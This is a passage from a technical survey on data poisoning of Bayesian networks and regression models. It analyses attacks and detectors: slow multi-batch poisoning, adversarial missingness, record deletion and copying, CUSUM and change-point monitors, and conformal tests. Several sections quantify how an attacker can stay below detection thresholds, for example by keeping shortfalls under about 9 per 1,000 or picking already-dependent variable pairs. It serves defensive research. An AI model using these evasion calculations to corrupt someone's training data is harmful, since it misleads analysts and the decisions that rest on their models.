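In three of the six long-duration attacks that Alsuwat and colleagues ran (adding A → E, shielding the collider E and removing A – T), the fourth batch contained no corrupt records, but the network changed when it arrived. The structure check would send this clean batch to offline review, even though the corrupt records had come in earlier batches.

A clean batch can complete an attack by chance. If the first three batches have raised χ² for a false edge to 3.5, random variation in a clean fourth batch has a 28% chance of pushing it above 3.84. Rejecting the fourth batch does not help, because the corrupt records from the earlier batches stay in the data and the next clean batch may set off the same alarm.

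Alsuwat and colleagues conclude that the defender cannot find what caused the change. This is true if the defender looks only at the last batch, but a defender who has stored the batches separately can leave each one out in turn and repeat the test. Suppose the first three batches held three, two and two of the seven records that create the edge A – E, and all other counts equal their expected values:

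| Batch left out | Corrupt records in it | χ² for A and E given T |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 4.2 |
| First | 3 | 1.5 |
| Second or third | 2 | 2.4 |
| Fourth | 0 | 4.7 |

Leaving out a corrupt batch lowers the statistic to well below 3.84, while leaving out the clean one raises it. In real data the ranking would be less reliable because the number of genuine patients in the critical cell varies by about one from batch to batch.

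### Pooling the batches

The critical cell for A – E contains travellers who have lung cancer but not tuberculosis, and a clean batch has about one. If the attacker adds two, the batch has three, which happens by chance in 9% of clean batches. Over four batches, the defender would expect about four such patients but would find eleven if the attacker added seven corrupt records. The probability of eleven or more in clean data is 0.004. This is much stronger evidence than any single batch gives, but the probability is above the 0.0018 threshold required after correction for 28 tests.

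Genuine patients sometimes push the count past the corrected threshold. Testing each batch alone catches the seven records 7% of the time, and testing the four batches together catches them 41% of the time. The pooled test does so well partly because it covers exactly the batches the attacker used, and a real defender would not know which ones those were.

The figure of 0.004 also depends on the graph, because the expected count comes from the number of travellers and the overall rate of lung cancer, assuming that travel and lung cancer are independent. A defender who compares only the counts in this one cell has about six trusted records to work with, and an exact test then gives 0.035.

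### Why the smallest attacks leave weak evidence

To add a false edge, an attack must make a test at the 5% level reject independence between two variables. If it does no more than that, a clean source would produce a result at least as strong about one time in twenty, so testing that pair on the merged data cannot give stronger evidence of poisoning.

The defender's advantage is knowing that some of the data arrived before the attack. Let f be the share of all records that arrived while the attack was under way. If the earlier data show no dependence between the two variables, the whole deviation comes from that share, and

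z(attack period) ≈ 1.96 / √f

where z is the square root of χ² with one degree of freedom.

| Share of records that arrived during the attack | z in those records | How often clean data would look as extreme |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (one batch of 2,000 in 20,000) | 6.2 | less than once in a billion |
| 40% (four batches) | 3.1 | 1 in 500 |
| 70% | 2.3 | 1 in 50 |
| 100% | 1.96 | 1 in 20 |

The normal approximation exaggerates the evidence in rare cells. For the seven records, the exact Poisson probabilities are 1 in 71,000 in one batch and about 1 in 250 when spread over four. The attacker still gains by working slowly, and gains most when the defender has no data from before the attack.

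An attacker who has seen the trusted data can do better still by choosing a pair of variables that already looks dependent by chance. If z is 1.5 in the trusted data, the four batches need a z of only 1.3 to create the edge, and about one clean source in five would produce a deviation that large.

A defender can change this limit by changing the learner's significance level. If the PC algorithm required χ² to exceed 9.8 instead of 3.84, every false edge would leave evidence strong enough to remain significant after correction for 28 tests, but true edges such as A – T would be easier to delete.

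### The latent-variable detector

Alzahrani and colleagues designed a detector for streaming data. They add a latent (unobserved) variable between two variables of interest to represent how strongly the data support a link between them. In practice, for each combination of the two variables' values, they count the matching records and track the peak height of a Beta distribution for that combination's share of all records. They treat a rise in the peak as normal and a drop as a sign of poisoning.

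The paper simulates 15 batches of 2,000 records for each type of attack. In each of the four experiments, the detector flagged two batches. The paper claims high accuracy and a low false positive rate, but the experiments do not measure either over repeated runs.

The formula for the peak shows what a drop requires. If q of K records have the combination and q is much smaller than K, the height is approximately

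ψ ≈ K / √(2πq)

Suppose all batches are the same size and the first t − 1 of them contained Q such records in total. Batch t adds x more. K grows by a factor of t / (t − 1), so the height drops only if √((Q + x) / Q) is larger than that factor. Squaring both sides and solving for x gives

x > Q · (2t − 1) / (t − 1)²

Since the average count per batch so far is Q / (t − 1), this is the same as

x > (2 + 1 / (t − 1)) · average count per batch

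The new batch must therefore contain more than twice the usual number of records with that combination. The factor is 3 at the second batch, 2.2 at the sixth and 2.07 at the fifteenth.

The published values agree with this. In the experiment on the false edge between B and L, the reported height for patients with lung cancer but no bronchitis was 243.4 at batch 6. It came from a Beta distribution with α = 401 and β = 11,601, which corresponds to 400 patients among 12,000 records. The approximation gives 239, or 243.5 when corrected for the fact that q is not negligible compared with K. The height at batch 5 was 257.5, which corresponds to 246 patients, so batch 6 added 154. A clean batch would add about 47, and about 110 were needed to lower the height.

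The same reconstruction works for all eight flagged batches:

| Attack studied | Combination whose height dropped | Batch | Records it added | Expected in a clean batch | Fewest that cause a drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove A – T | A = yes, T = yes | 3 | 4 | 1.0 | 3 |
| Remove A – T | A = yes, T = yes | 8 | 6 | 1.0 | 4 |
| Add B – L | B = no, L = yes | 6 | 154 | 47 | about 110 |
| Add B – L | B = yes, L = yes | 14 | 154 | 63 | about 137 |
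| Add A – E | A = yes, E = yes | 3 | 15 | 2.0 | 7 |
| Add A – E | A = yes, E = yes | 12 | 12 | 2.0 | 9 |
| Shield E | T = yes, L = yes | 4 | 4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Shield E | T = yes, L = yes | 13 | 4 | 1.1 | 1 |

The detector catches only very large attacks on common combinations. In the B – L experiment, the two flagged batches each had about 90 to 110 more patients than expected, but in the 2019 experiment, seven corrupt records were enough to add that edge. Seven more patients would raise the count from 47 to 54, far below 110.

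It has the opposite fault for rare combinations. Once the average has settled at its expected value, three travellers with tuberculosis in one batch cause a drop, and 8% of clean batches have that many. The corresponding figure for patients with both tuberculosis and lung cancer is 11%. In the published run, the reported heights imply that batches 5 to 12, which were accepted as clean, contained no patients with both diseases, the records the detector was designed to find. A single such patient would therefore have been enough to cause a drop. Data simulated from the standard tables would contain about nine of these patients in those batches, and would contain none only about once in 9,400 runs.

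The results for removing A – T are the hardest to explain. An attacker removes that edge by taking away travellers with tuberculosis, which makes the peak higher. Batch 2 had no such patient, and the height doubled from 541.9 to 1,083.2. The two flagged batches instead gained four and six travellers with tuberculosis. The detector responded to a real change in the counts, but that change makes the evidence for the edge stronger.

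The totals also seem to include rejected batches. The Beta parameters at batch 8 add up to 16,002, which is the records from eight full batches plus 2 from the starting distribution, even though batch 3 had already been rejected. If so, corrupt records that the detector caught still raise the average used to judge later batches.

This rule is unlikely to detect a slow attack. At batch 6, a drop requires at least five travellers with E = yes, and a batch with two genuine and two corrupt ones has only four. If the batch passes, its corrupt records raise the average and make the next drop harder to cause. Alzahrani and colleagues leave long-duration attacks, and attacks with very few corrupt records, to future work.

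### Moving and frozen references

The rising average is an example of a problem that network security researchers described years earlier. In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied a detector that learns the normal pattern of traffic on an internet provider's network. Every week, the operator retrains the detector on the previous week's traffic, after removing any anomalies the detector found. An attacker who plans to flood a target first adds extra traffic along the same route, so that the detector learns to accept heavy traffic there.

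In what they call the Boiling Frog attack, the attacker adds a little traffic at first and more each week. This raised the detector's miss rate as high as the faster attacks did, with far less added traffic, but took longer. The group had reported a year earlier that three weeks of growth at 5% a week gave the attacker a 50% chance of evading detection. Their defence was a median-based version of the detector, which limits how far extreme values can shift what it learns.

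Removing suspicious data before retraining does not prevent this kind of drift. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) assumes that the operator retrains only on data that raised no alert. This makes the attack harder because the attacker must keep the poisoned readings below the alarm threshold, but gradual changes can still get through.

The same thing can happen to a Bayesian network. Suppose one source supplies whole batches, each with 1,000 smokers, and wants the network to understate their risk of lung cancer. The true rate is 10%. The defender compares each batch with the ten most recent accepted ones and rejects it if the parent–child monitor, a standardised count of lung cancers among smokers, goes beyond ±2.9. The attacker always sends 20 fewer cases than the average of those ten batches:

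| Batch | Lung cancers among 1,000 smokers | Z against the last ten batches | Z against the original 10% | Z for all batches so far against the original 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | −2.1 | −2.1 | −2.1 |
| 2 | 78 | −2.1 | −2.3 | −3.1 |
| 5 | 71 | −2.2 | −3.1 | −5.8 |
| 10 | 53 | −2.4 | −5.0 | −10.6 |

The moving reference accepts every batch, and after ten batches its estimate of the rate is 6.8%. If the reference instead consisted of all accepted data, starting with 20,000 trusted records, the estimate would still fall to 8.7%. A frozen reference, which new batches cannot alter, catches the attack at the fifth batch. Running the monitor across all batches without restarting it catches the attack at the second batch.

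*The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) tests this kind of frozen detector on gradual drift. These detectors use a model that predicts the next observation, and compare its recent errors with those recorded before the drift began.

A frozen reference has its own sampling error, which never averages out. With 10,000 trusted smokers, the estimated rate is typically wrong by about 3 cases per 1,000. If the defender treats the estimate as exact, an error of that size pushes the accumulated Z to 2.9 after about 84 clean batches. To prevent such false alarms, the defender can include the error in the calculation. For a shortfall of d cases per 1,000 smokers over m batches, the size of Z is then

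|Z| = d / √(90/m + 9)

As m grows, this approaches d/3 but never exceeds it. A shortfall of fewer than about 9 cases per 1,000 is therefore unlikely ever to reach the limit of 2.9, however many batches arrive. The attacker could keep the apparent rate at a little over 9% instead of 10% indefinitely. Detecting smaller shortfalls would require more trusted data.

A frozen reference will also keep raising alarms about accurate data if the population a clinic serves changes. A reasonable compromise is to use an up-to-date network for diagnosis and an older one for detection, and to update the older one only with data verified in some other way, such as by checking a sample of records against patients' files.

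### Cumulative sums

A monitor that accumulates evidence responds slowly after a long clean period. In the last example, it passed its limit two batches after the attack began. If 40 clean batches had come first, it would have taken seven. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) avoids this delay by never falling below zero, so a long clean period does not offset a recent excess.

For the critical cell of the A – E attack, the defender can use

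S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + x(t) − 2)

where x(t) is the number of travellers in batch t with lung cancer but not tuberculosis. Subtracting 2 puts the dividing line between the one such patient in a typical clean batch and the three in a batch with two corrupt records. The defender raises an alarm when S reaches a chosen limit. A limit of 3 gives a false alarm about once in 123 clean batches, a limit of 4 about once in 410, and a limit of 5 about once in 1,350. With 28 similar sums, a limit of 5 would give about one false alarm in 48 batches.

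The table compares an attacker who stops after seven corrupt records with one who continues to send two per batch. In both cases each batch has one genuine patient in the cell:

| Batch | Patients in the cell, attack stops at seven | S | Patients in the cell, attack continues | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

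The continuing attack reaches the limit at the fifth batch, after ten corrupt records. The smaller attack never reaches it, and S falls again once that attack ends. When the number of genuine patients varies as it would in practice, the sum catches the seven-record attack in about 28% of cases, four times the rate for testing batches one at a time, with a similar false alarm rate per batch. Pooling has a higher rate, 41%, because it relies on knowing which four batches to combine, and the sum does not.

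Some detectors instead require several suspicious observations in a row. The main detector in *The Boiling Frog Threshold* raises an alarm only after the error has stayed above its threshold for a set number of consecutive steps, between 1 and 20, and the one in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* does so only if every residual in a window is too large. This reduces false alarms, but a single normal observation cancels all the evidence before it. If the attacker adds two records to each of four batches and the defender regards a count of three as suspicious, each batch reaches that count 65% of the time, but all four do so only 18% of the time.

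### Finding when a change began

A change-point test compares all the batches before a given date with all the batches after it, and repeats this for every possible date. The date with the largest difference is an estimate of when the poisoning started. The test needs no trusted data, and it would help a defender whose alarm went off on a clean batch, because it shows how far back to look.

For example, suppose 15 batches each contain 1,000 smokers, and lung cancers among them fall from 100 to 80 per batch after the tenth. Comparing the first ten batches with the last five gives a χ² of 15.8. A split after the fifth batch gives only 3.9, because it groups five unaffected batches with the five affected ones. There are 14 possible splits, so the largest result has to pass a stricter threshold. Correcting for the splits raises the threshold from 3.84 to 8.5, and correcting for 28 tests as well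 raises it to 14.7, which 15.8 still exceeds.

For a whole Bayesian network, the likelihood-ratio statistic G² splits into one part for each variable and its parents, so the defender can see which conditional probability table changed. As with tests of single batches, the defender must also scan the pairs without an edge to find new dependences. For Gaussian models, the same scan compares partial correlations before and after each date.

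Neighbouring splits share most of their data, so the simple correction is stricter than it needs to be. Shuffling the order of the batches many times and recording the largest statistic each time gives a more accurate threshold, if clean batches do not follow a trend. A change-point test can't detect an attack that began with the first batch and continued at a constant rate, because there are no clean batches to compare against.

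### Tests that remain valid at every look

A defender who checks the accumulated evidence after every batch has many chances to raise a false alarm. With a limit of ±1.96 and batches of equal size, the probability of at least one false alarm is 5% after one check and about 19% after ten. It approaches 100% if the checks continue indefinitely.

A running likelihood ratio solves this. After each batch, the defender multiplies the ratio by the probability of the new count under an assumed attack, divided by its probability in clean data. If clean counts follow a Poisson distribution with mean 1.045 and the assumed attack adds two records per batch, a count of x multiplies the ratio by

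(3.045 / 1.045)^x · e⁻²

In clean data the expected value of the ratio stays at one, so by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The defender can therefore check the ratio after every batch and stop at any time. The false alarm probability is at most 5% with a threshold of 20, or 0.05/28 with a threshold of 560.

In the seven-record attack, the counts of 3, 3, 3 and 2 raise the ratio to 43, which is enough for a single test chosen in advance but not for 28 tests. A ratio of 43 is comparable to a p-value of 1/43, or 0.023. The fixed test of the same four batches gave a smaller p-value, 0.004, because it doesn't have to remain valid if testing stops at any time. If the attacker continued to send two records per batch, the ratio would pass 560 at the sixth batch, after twelve corrupt records.

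Clean data reduce the ratio to roughly 0.00015 after ten typical batches. An attack that began at the eleventh batch would need to continue for 13 batches before the ratio reached 560. The defender can start a new ratio with every batch and take a weighted sum of the ratios, with weights that sum to at most one. If the ratio that starts at batch s has weight 1/(s(s + 1)), the same attack would cross the threshold after about ten batches. A cumulative sum responds faster because its guarantee is weaker. It controls the average time between false alarms, but it will eventually raise one in an endless stream of clean data.

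These guarantees hold only if the defender knows the clean rate. An estimate from a few trusted records can be wrong enough to invalidate the guarantees, so the defender should allow for a range of plausible rates.

### Limits on time instead of numbers

Most threat models limit how many records an attacker can corrupt. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, argue that this limit is often unrealistic, since one person can pose as many users or keep posting data online. They instead limit the attack in time, using a timestamp on each record that shows when it became available. The attacker cannot set timestamps directly, but can choose when to submit a record, or block a genuine one and resubmit it later.

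They describe an attack by two numbers, counted in periods such as months or batches:

- Earliness is the number of periods from the first corrupt record to the end of data collection, including both.
- Duration is the number of periods from the first corrupt record to the last, including both.

A one-step attack in the final batch has an earliness of one and a duration of one. The 2019 attacks whose fourth batch was clean have a duration of at most three, and an earliness of four if they began in the first batch.

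The temporal aggregation defence trains a new classifier in each period on the data from the latest n periods. Its prediction is the majority vote of the latest k classifiers. An attack that lasts τ periods can affect at most τ + n − 1 classifiers, no matter how many records it contains. If the winning label leads by enough votes, the attack cannot change the result. A similar guarantee holds for earliness, because an attack that began at most τ periods ago can affect at most τ classifiers.

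Wang and Feizi tested this by predicting the categories of 191,939 news headlines from 71 months. A classifier trained only on the latest month was right 54.09% of the time. Voting with n = 1 and k = 24 was nearly as accurate. For a sizable share of the headlines, no attack could have changed the prediction if it began within the last 8 to 11 months or lasted at most 6 to 9 months.

The experiment also shows how much unpoisoned data can drift. When the training period grew from one month to twelve, accuracy on world news fell from 59.00% to 25.56%, while accuracy on travel rose from 52.30% to 62.26%. A defender who keeps the same reference for a year would have trouble with world news but not with travel.

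This idea could be applied to graphical models by learning a network from each period and taking a majority vote on every edge, though nobody appears to have tested it. If 24 networks, each learned from a single batch, all agreed about an edge, an attack would have to last at least 12 batches to overturn the majority. But a batch of 2,000 is too small to find the edge A – T. Learning each network from ten batches would provide enough data, but an attack lasting τ batches could then affect τ + 9 networks, so a three-batch attack could affect 12 networks and threaten a unanimous vote.

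The guarantee is weakest against slow poisoning because it does not cover attacks that last longer than its limit. It still forces an attacker to start sooner and continue for longer. Wang and Feizi suggest that the delay gives detection methods more data, and this helps a cumulative sum if the attacker must keep adding corrupt records throughout.

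## Poisoning that leaves no unusual record

An attacker can change a learned network without inventing or altering any record, by hiding some genuine records and copying others. In 20,000 records from the Chest Clinic network, about ten patients have both visited Asia (A) and caught tuberculosis (T). Hiding five of them lowers χ² for A and T given E (tuberculosis or lung cancer) from 16.7 to 3.3, below the threshold of 3.84, so the PC algorithm deletes the edge between A and T. Scoring the remaining 19,995 records one by one cannot reveal the attack, because they are all genuine.

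We calculated the Chest Clinic figures in this section from the network's probability tables, assuming batches of 2,000 records in which each count equals its expected value.

### Hiding entries in signed records

If a laboratory digitally signs every record it produces, someone who handles the data later cannot alter a record or forge a new one, but can still leave entries out. In *Deception by Omission*, Koyuncu, Yener and colleagues (2023) studied an attack they call adversarial missingness, in which a data provider holds complete, genuine records and passes them on with chosen entries left blank. Gaps are common in medical data, so they raise little suspicion.

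The attack exploits an assumption about why entries are missing. Statisticians call missingness ignorable when, roughly, the chance that an entry is missing depends only on values that remain visible. A learner can then use the visible entries without modelling why the others are missing. If a clinic tends to leave out smoking and cancer entries for smokers with cancer, that chance depends on the hidden values themselves, and a learner that ignores this gets a biased result.

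The attacker chooses a false distribution and looks for a pattern of gaps that meets four conditions:

- The false distribution fits the graph the attacker wants, such as the true graph with one edge removed.
- Its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution stays below a limit, because an auditor with independent data may compare the two.
- The average share of missing entries stays below another limit, so that the modeller does not reject the data as too incomplete.
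- The learner, given the partial data, arrives at the false distribution.

Meeting all four at once is a hard optimisation problem, so Koyuncu and colleagues split it into two steps. The attacker first finds the false distribution closest to the true one, then searches for a set of missing entries that leads the learner to that false distribution, with a penalty for each missing entry.

### Why the remaining data fit the wrong graph

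The simplest version of the attack uses rejection sampling. For each combination v of values of the chosen variables, the attacker computes the ratio

Λ(v) = P_false(v) / P_true(v)

and leaves the entries visible with probability Λ(v) / Λ_max, where Λ_max is the largest ratio. The share of records that have the values v and keep them visible is then P_true(v) · Λ(v) / Λ_max, which equals P_false(v) / Λ_max. The visible values therefore occur in exactly the proportions of the false distribution. To remove an edge, the attacker only has to hide entries for the variable it points to and that variable's parents.

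Suppose an attacker wants to hide the edge from smoking to lung cancer in a batch of 2,000. The table shows how many patients lose both entries under two choices of false distribution:

| Patients | Records | Hidden, closest false distribution | Hidden, lower cancer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers with lung cancer | 100 | 90 | 91 |
| Smokers without | 900 | 728 | 0 |
| Non-smokers with lung cancer | 10 | 0 | 0 |
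| Non-smokers without | 990 | 818 | 90 → 0 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,636 | 91 |

The arrow marks 90 records that the attacker would also hide to keep the share of smokers at 50%. The attacker can leave them visible if the share is allowed to fall to 48%.

With the closest false distribution, 5.5% of both the visible smokers and the visible non-smokers have lung cancer, which matches the overall rate, but 82% of the records are missing two entries. If the attacker lets the cancer rate fall to 1% in both groups, fewer than 5% of the records have missing entries. However, the divergence from the true distribution rises from 0.022 to 0.073 (in natural logarithms), and a defender who knows how common lung cancer is would notice the low rate at once. A tighter limit on missing entries therefore makes it harder for the attacker to stay within a limit on divergence, and vice versa.

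Koyuncu and colleagues state in a lemma that the visible data match the false distribution for every pattern of gaps. The formula above guarantees this only for records that keep at least one of the chosen entries. When a record is missing all of them, the match also requires the remaining variables to have the same distribution in the true and false models, and in this example they do not. All 91 patients with hidden entries have E = yes, because they have lung cancer. A learner that uses incomplete records could partly infer the missing values, whereas a PC program that drops those records would leave the edge out of its graph.

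### Results with graph learners

Koyuncu and colleagues tried to remove a single edge in each of three experiments, all with continuous data. In two, a neural network chose which values to hide by simulating the learner's response and adjusting the pattern until the learner reached the false model. As a control, they hid the same amount of data at random. The table shows how often the edge disappeared with two of the learners. MissDAG maximises the likelihood of the visible data, and MissPC is a version of the PC algorithm for incomplete data. The ranges for MissDAG come from five starting points.

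| Data | Entries hidden | MissDAG, chosen gaps | MissDAG, random gaps | MissPC, chosen gaps | MissPC, random gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 simulated variables, 1,000 records | 27% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 6 simulated variables, 50,000 records | about 23% | 100% | 0–100% | 5% | 0% |
| 11 measured variables, 853 records | 13.9% | 70–95% | 15–50% | 100% | 100% |

Only the smallest experiment shows clearly that the attack can mislead the PC algorithm. In the six-variable experiment, the attacker only weakened the edge, from 0.4 to 0.25. A method that discards weights below 0.3 would miss it, but a significance test on thousands of complete records can still detect it. In the last experiment, MissPC lost the edge even with random gaps, so its result is not evidence that the attack worked or failed. The "true" graph there was also uncertain, because it was another learner's output on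 the complete data and differed from the accepted graph by 12 edges.

### Other ways of handling gaps

Many analysts handle missing values more simply. Koyuncu, Gittens and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting the Data Gap*, extended the attack to three common methods:

- Complete-case analysis drops every record that has a gap.
- Mean imputation fills each gap with the average of the visible values.
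- Regression imputation predicts the missing value from the other entries.

The attacks targeted coefficients in linear and logistic regression, not causal graphs. An attack succeeded if it made an important variable look irrelevant, with an average p-value above 0.05. In an illustration with two variables, hiding one of them in 8.4% of the records raised its p-value to 0.688 but lowered the classifier's accuracy only from 83.6% to 83.1%, so a defender monitoring accuracy would have seen little change.

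On four real data sets, the attacks hid between 4.5% and 18.1% of the target variable's values, except for one that hid 40.2%. They succeeded every time the modeller used the method the attacker had prepared for, while hiding the same number of values at random never succeeded. Attacks designed for complete-case analysis usually worked against the other two methods too, but those designed for mean imputation did poorly against the others. MICE, a more elaborate imputation program, was the most resistant, but attacks still succeeded against it on two of the data sets.

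The result for complete-case analysis matters most for the PC algorithm, because a program that drops incomplete records before each independence test is performing complete-case analysis. *Exploiting the Data Gap* shows that in large samples, dropping these records is equivalent to weighting each record by its probability of being complete. An attacker who controls which values are missing can therefore set those weights and change the counts in the contingency table.

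The same paper tests two defences based on data valuation, which scores each training record by how useful it is for predicting a clean validation set and discards the lowest-scoring records. Neither was designed for incomplete data, so the modeller filled the gaps first. KNN-Shapley restored the significance of the target variable in a housing data set after discarding 30% of the records. LAVA failed on a wine data set even after discarding half. The paper calls both defences ineffective, which is slightly too negative about KNN-Shapley, but losing 30% of the data would be a serious problem for a network whose weakest edge depends on ten patients.

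### Deleting and copying whole records

Carreau and colleagues let the attacker delete or copy whole records by giving each one a whole-number weight. A weight of 0 deletes the record, 1 leaves it alone, and 2 or more keeps that many copies. There is a limit on the combined number of deletions and extra copies, and another on the copies of any one record. Within those limits, the attacker brings the posterior (the analyst's probability distribution for the model's parameters after seeing the data) as close as possible to a chosen target.

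In a study of 16,560 Mexican businesses, the estimated average effect of microcredit on profit was −4.71 with the true data, and the 95% credible interval included zero. Twenty deletions and copies of records, or 0.12% of the data, changed the estimate to 6.28, with an interval from 0.02 to 12.43. On 404 records of Boston house prices, 30 manipulations reduced the estimated effect of an extra room from 3.2 to 0.8 but barely changed the estimated effect of the house's age.

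The attacker in those experiments has to specify a complete target posterior. *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas, 2026) removes this requirement, so the attacker can target a single average or the decision that depends on it. In a survey of soil along the river Meuse, deleting 20 of 152 sites reduced the estimated effect of frequent flooding on zinc levels from 0.42 to 0.05. The credible interval was 0.18 to 0.66 before the deletion and included zero afterward.

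Their other case concerns radon in 919 Minnesota homes. A regulator will order remedial work on a new home if the expected health cost exceeds the work's price of 2,000. The expected cost is 2,188 with the true data. Deleting seven homes from the data lowers it to 1,976, and the regulator does nothing. The attacker could delete only homes outside the new home's county, but the attack still worked because the model shares information between counties. Naveiro and colleagues chose a county where the decision was already fairly close, so most decisions would probably take more deletions to reverse.

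These attacks target posteriors, and neither paper tests structure learning. Both papers assume that the form of the model is fixed and that the attacker knows it and all the data. The attacks therefore apply most directly to the probability tables of a Bayesian network whose graph is already fixed. Deleting the records of five of the ten travellers with tuberculosis cuts the estimated risk for travellers from 5% to 2.6%. Halving the estimated risk of lung cancer among smokers would take 526 deletions from 20,000 records, because that estimate is based on a thousand cases.

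Naveiro and colleagues point out that a defender can use the same calculations to find the fewest deletions that would reverse a conclusion. The equivalent for the PC algorithm is to count the deletions needed to move each independence test across its threshold. The test for A – T needs five, which is a reason not to base any important decision on that edge alone.

### Checks that could respond

Records that are true one by one can still be wrong as a collection, so the defender needs information about what the collection should contain:

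| Attack | Check | What the check assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden entries | Compare patients with and without gaps, separately for each source | Honest gaps follow a known pattern |
| Withheld records | Look for gaps in serial numbers | The laboratory assigns and signs the numbers before the attacker sees the records |
| Withheld records of one kind | Compare pooled counts with the trusted data | The trusted data predate the attack and the population is stable |
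| Copied records | Look for repeated identifiers | Every genuine record has its own identifier |
| Any of these | Compare with an independent sample | The attacker cannot influence the sample, and it comes from the same population |

The defender can check for hidden entries by treating "missing" as another value in the distribution test. In the smoking example, all 91 patients with gaps have E = yes, but only about six would if the gaps were random. An attacker could hide E and the X-ray result too, but 75 of the 91 would still have dyspnoea, when 40 would be expected. To disguise this, the attacker would also have to hide entries for many ordinary patients, which would raise the missing rate.

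Gaps are rarely random even in data that no one has tampered with. For example, a clinic may skip tests for patients who seem healthy. *Exploiting the Data Gap* notes that the mechanism that produced the gaps cannot in general be identified from the incomplete data. An unusual pattern at one source is therefore a reason to ask for the missing values, but it does not prove an attack.

Counting records is a weak check. If patient numbers vary by chance alone, the size of a 2,000-record batch typically varies by about 45, so nobody would notice one missing patient. Each batch should contain, on average, one traveller with tuberculosis. If an attacker withholds these travellers' records, any single batch still looks normal, since 37% of clean batches have none. Starting from 20,000 trusted records, the attacker needs 16 such batches to delete the edge A – T.

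Pooled counts would reveal this attack in time. If the defender knows the true rate, seven batches without such a patient have a probability of 0.0009 in clean data, below the corrected level of 0.0018. If the defender must estimate the rate from the ten trusted cases, detection takes nine batches. An attacker who withholds only some of these patients would be harder to catch but would need longer to delete the edge.

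Carreau and colleagues warn that removing duplicates may discard valid data, and that their attack also works with deletions alone. The loss of valid data would be extreme with yes/no variables. Only 128 different Chest Clinic records are possible, and the most common one appears about 580 times in a clean batch. Removing duplicates by content would leave at most 128 records and lose the frequencies needed to estimate the probabilities. The defender therefore has to compare identifiers, such as a signed serial number, that would be the same on every copy. Limiting how many records each source may contribute also restricts copying.

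An attacker who can only copy genuine records is at a disadvantage in this network. The smallest set of false records that creates the edge A – E has seven records, which describe travellers with lung cancer and a normal X-ray, but a sample of 20,000 genuine records has only about a one in five chance of containing such a patient. The attacker could instead copy travellers with abnormal X-rays, but would need about 16 copies, which would stand out in a single batch that usually contains one such patient.

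An independent sample can expose all of these attacks, but it may have to be large, and the edges that are easiest to hide need the largest samples. By the usual large-sample approximation, a test on about 175 independent patients has an 80% chance of detecting the link between smoking and lung cancer. Detecting the link between travel and tuberculosis with the same reliability takes about 9,700 patients.

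### Whether effective poisoning must be detectable

Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, argue that an attack strong enough to work must leave evidence. Their Conformal Separability Test compares a data set known to be clean with a suspect one. It builds on conformal prediction, which gives a set of plausible labels for each new item instead of a single prediction. The test works as follows:

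1. For an item and a possible label, compute a p-value from each data set. This is the share of examples that fit at least as badly as the new item would with that label.
2. Keep the labels whose p-value exceeds a threshold ε. This gives one set of plausible labels from the clean data and another from the suspect data.
3. If the two sets have no label in common, flag the item.

If both data sets are clean, each label set misses the true label with probability at most ε. According to the theorem, the two sets therefore share a label with probability at least (1 − ε)², so when ε is 0.05, at most 9.75% of items trigger a false alarm. The proof assumes that the two data sequences are independent, but both include the item under test, so they cannot be independent unless that item never varies. Adding the two error probabilities gives a limit of 10% without this assumption.

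Detection then follows almost directly from how Esfandiari and colleagues define an effective attack. The attacker's label must be implausible for the item given the clean data and the only plausible label given the poisoned data, so the two sets of plausible labels cannot overlap. The theorem also requires a finite number of labels and exchangeable clean data, meaning that the order of the records carries no information. It covers trigger attacks, in which the attacker modifies existing items so that a model responds to a hidden signal, such as a small coloured patch on an image. It does not cover regression or attacks that add items.

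In experiments on two sets of images, the test missed about as many poisoned items as the best existing method, with slightly fewer false alarms. The experimenters gave the test images that carried the trigger, but a real defender might not see one until the attacker used it. A flag is also weak evidence by itself, because on one data set the test flagged 9.8% of the images with triggers even when the training data contained no poison.

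*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) reports a much less encouraging result. The attacker adds invented points instead of altering genuine ones, and keeps them close enough to the clean data that none looks like an outlier. A weight between 0 and 1 sets how much the attacker favours damage over concealment. The attacker knows the training data and the model, but not the defence.

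Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested three defences on four data sets. TRIM repeatedly fits the model to the points with the smallest errors, Huber regression limits the influence of large errors, and SEVER removes points that have an unusually strong influence on the model. When the attacker put most weight on concealment, most of the defences made predictions worse than no defence did, although the concealed points also did less damage to an unprotected model. In one illustration, TRIM discarded several genuine points and kept every poisoned one. They also propose a defence called BayesClean, which uses the model's uncertainty about each prediction to decide which points to reject. They report that it improves on earlier methods when the attack is stealthy and the number of poisoned points is large.

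The two papers' results are compatible. One proves that a defender who has clean data for comparison can detect a particular kind of attack. The other shows that methods that look for badly fitting points fail when the attacker avoids creating any.

The failure in regression carries over to graphical models more readily than the theorem does. The conflict score also flags records that fit badly, and it misses some of the most harmful records. The conformal test could treat one variable of a network as the label, but an attack can change the graph without changing any prediction. For example, seven false records that create the edge A – E raise the estimated probability of E = yes among travellers without tuberculosis from 5.5% to 8.9%. The most probable value is still "no", so the attack does not count as effective under the theorem's definition and the guarantee does not apply.

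A weaker version of the argument holds for graphs. If a source keeps sending data in which two variables have a dependence that the trusted population lacks, a test that compares the right counts will eventually detect the difference. But as with slow poisoning, a false edge can appear long before that evidence is convincing. Without trusted data from before the attack, or a sample the attacker could not influence, the defender cannot tell a dependence created by selective hiding from a real one.

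## Handling flagged data, limiting undetected harm and testing the detector

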